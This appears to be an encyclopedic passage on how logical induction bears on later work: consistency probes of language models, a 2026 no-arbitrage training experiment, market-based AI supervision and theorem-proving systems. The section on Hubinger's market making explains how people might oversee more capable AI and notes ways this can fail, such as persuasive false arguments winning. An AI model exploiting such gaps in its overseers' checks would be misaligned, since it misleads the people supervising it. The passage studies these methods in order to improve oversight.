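In 2022 Collin Burns, Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2016 review of MIRI, and two colleagues applied a consistency rule to a language model's internal activity instead of its answers. They wanted to find out what the model represents as true without supplying any correct answers. They recorded its activity as it read a statement and then the statement's negation, and trained a small program to turn each recording into a probability.

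The program gets one penalty if the two probabilities don't add up to 1 and another for uncertainty. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the first penalty is (0.8 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.01. The second is the square of the smaller probability, 0.09. Without the second penalty, the program could avoid any penalty by answering 0.5 every time.

The method only resembles logical induction. Its requirement that the two probabilities add up to 1 comes from ordinary probability theory, and it has no traders and no sequence of days. But its designers had to deal with the fact that uninformative answers can also be consistent, which is a problem for any attempt to train for consistency.

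### Training against a trader

The September 2026 experiment does credit logical induction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposed that a language model understands a set of words to the extent that a limited trader cannot make a guaranteed profit from the model's answers. The limit is on how many related claims the trader can combine in one bet, usually two or three. Dragonevskiy wrote that the paper borrowed the intuition of a bounded trader from Garrabrant and colleagues. The paper also drew on pseudo-distributions, the idea Terence Tao had mentioned at the n-Category Café.

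A theorem in the paper explains why ordinary training can leave a model open to such a trader. Suppose half the training text comes from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim a 70% probability after a question in the first style and 30% after the same question in the second. A trader can sell the claim at 70 cents, buy it at 30 cents, and keep 40 cents whether or not it is true. More text of the same kind does not remove the problem, because the model already predicts each group's text correctly.

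Dragonevskiy first measured the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against four existing models, which were small for 2026 at 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if the typical profit was below 5 cents per dollar staked for every model. The typical profit was 2.4 cents or less for every model, but the questions were all in a single format. When the trader could bet on the same claim in Russian and in English, the average profit was 15 cents against the smallest model and 6.4 cents against the largest, so the training experiments concentrated on such bets and on negation.

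The first training experiment penalized a 1.5-billion-parameter model by the amount of the trader's profit. The profit on negation almost vanished, but two of the four training runs produced models that were consistent but no longer tracked the truth. Some gave every claim 50%, and others were extremely confident regardless of the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for giving the wrong probability to claims with known answers. The table compares the results, with profits in cents per dollar staked.

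| Training | Profit from negation | Profit across languages | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 | 55% |
| Correct answers | 28.2 | 11.6 | 83% |
| Correct answers and probabilities | 11.8 | 13.7 | not given |
| Correct answers, probabilities and a trader | 0.15 | 4.1 | 85% |

The third row separates the effect of the trader from that of the extra penalty. The penalty alone more than halved the profit from negation but did not reduce disagreements between languages, which only the trader did. Eight of the ten runs with both the trader and the penalty stayed stable.

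These bets came from a fixed list. In another experiment, a small neural network had to find profitable bets among four genuine ones and four decoys, without anyone telling it which were genuine. It learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine ones, up from about 50%. This is the part closest to logical induction, where traders also have to discover mistakes in the prices.

The method had limits. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed, although later runs with different settings did not. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had scored well within a single format partly because it was almost completely confident about nearly everything. The training also did nothing to stop models from inventing facts, because a trader who knows only logic cannot exploit a model that consistently assigns a high probability to the earth being flat.

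The experiment does borrow from the logical induction criterion, but only in part. Its trader profits immediately from relations that the experimenter built into the questions, and does not build up wealth over time or bet on theorems before they are proved. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the measure of guaranteed profit is much older, so a similar experiment could have come from de Finetti's work alone. No company is known to have used the method in a product.

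### Markets as a way to supervise AI

A different group of proposals uses markets to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed training one model to predict what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model looks for the argument that would move the person's opinion furthest from that prediction. The two take turns until the prediction stops changing, and the developers then use the first model to answer questions.

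Hubinger explained the idea with a prediction market. If shares in a claim cost 30 cents and you have an argument that will raise the price to 60 cents, you can buy shares, publish the argument and double your money. If many people could do this and the price still stays at 30 cents, probably nobody has an argument that would change it.

Logical induction uses much the same reasoning, that prices are good if no trader can profit from them. Hubinger worked at MIRI and thanked Abram Demski for discussions, so some influence is likely, but the body of the proposal does not mention the theory. A major difference is that traders in a logical inductor gain or lose according to what the deductive process proves, while traders in Hubinger's market gain or lose according to what a person ends up believing, so a persuasive false argument can win.

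A reader raised a problem with long calculations. Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time and needs the total of a thousand numbers. The second model would need to present roughly a thousand small sums. In a debate between two models, the person could instead trace a disputed total through smaller and smaller halves of the list, which takes about ten steps.

One way around this is to let an argument include the first model's predictions for the two halves of the list, so that the person only has to add them. But the person then relies on predictions they cannot check, and these can support each other in a circle. The model might support "8 − 5 = 2" with its prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that prediction with the first claim. A deductive process would eventually refute both.

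Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available language models could play the two roles, but did not implement the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes an alternative to debate in which several language models trade on a shared probability as they add evidence.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have developed the idea of a market in two directions. Their 2024 paper on betting is the only one of these projects that openly starts from logical induction, which they hoped to replace. One of their complaints was that a logical inductor has to assume some formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic. They thought an ideal market would instead explain why we trust formal theories, "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market". They said that an ordinary auction could run their market in practice, but the paper contains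 only theory.

Their later paper, *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), is more practical. It extends Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no forecasts and describes working software for buying and selling information. The software addresses a weakness in paying for information according to how much it seems to help. Suppose you give an event a 10% chance. A seller knows one fact that would raise your estimate to 40%, and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the seller's reward depends on how much the forecast appears to have improved, the seller earns twice as much by withholding the second fact.

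To solve this, they let a language model inspect the first fact for the buyer and buy further information about it before deciding. They offer the software for question-and-answer sites, product reviews and fact-checking, and say their related method for supervising AI is still imperfect. The software prices information for a buyer and does not assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### AI systems that prove theorems

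AI systems that do mathematics are the most natural place to look for logical induction's influence, because they constantly deal with logical uncertainty. A system searching for a proof can try only a tiny fraction of the possible steps, so it needs to guess which ones will lead to a proof. Such systems solved many open problems in 2025 and 2026.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early example, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network suggests the next step and estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion. It learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, with Lean checking the results. General language models can also write an argument in ordinary language and then check it, or translate it into Lean. Their estimates of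 what is likely to be true come from the text they trained on and from feedback on earlier attempts.

AlphaProof's network improves in a way that loosely resembles logical induction. It makes estimates before a proof exists and adjusts when the result arrives, much as a market adjusts when a trader wins or loses. But AlphaProof uses one trained network instead of a market of traders, and its training does not require its estimates for different statements to obey the laws of probability. The estimates also concern how easily the system can finish a proof, not how likely a statement is to be true.

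No developer of these systems is known to have credited logical induction in a technical report. One likely reason is that the main problem in theorem proving is deciding where to direct effort, and the 2016 algorithm has no method for that. Levine's 2026 survey recommends logical induction for agents that face an unfamiliar program, but his example of an AI tool for proving inequalities does not use it. The tool returns either a checkable proof or the word "unknown", with no probability.

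However, AI has begun to help with another part of MIRI's mathematics. Levine reports that researchers have formalized in Lean the theory of programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and that an automated system writes the proofs for particular pairs of programs.

Good probabilities for conjectures would still be useful, for example to a mathematician deciding whether to spend a year trying to prove a statement or refute it. Researchers could test a language model by asking it for the probabilities of several hundred open conjectures and scoring them as proofs and refutations arrive. No published test of this kind is known to draw on logical induction. An arbitrage test would not require waiting for proofs. For instance, before anyone had settled the Poincaré conjecture, researchers could have checked whether a model gave it at least as high a probability as William Thurston's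 broader conjecture, which implies it. But a model that gave both 50% would have passed.
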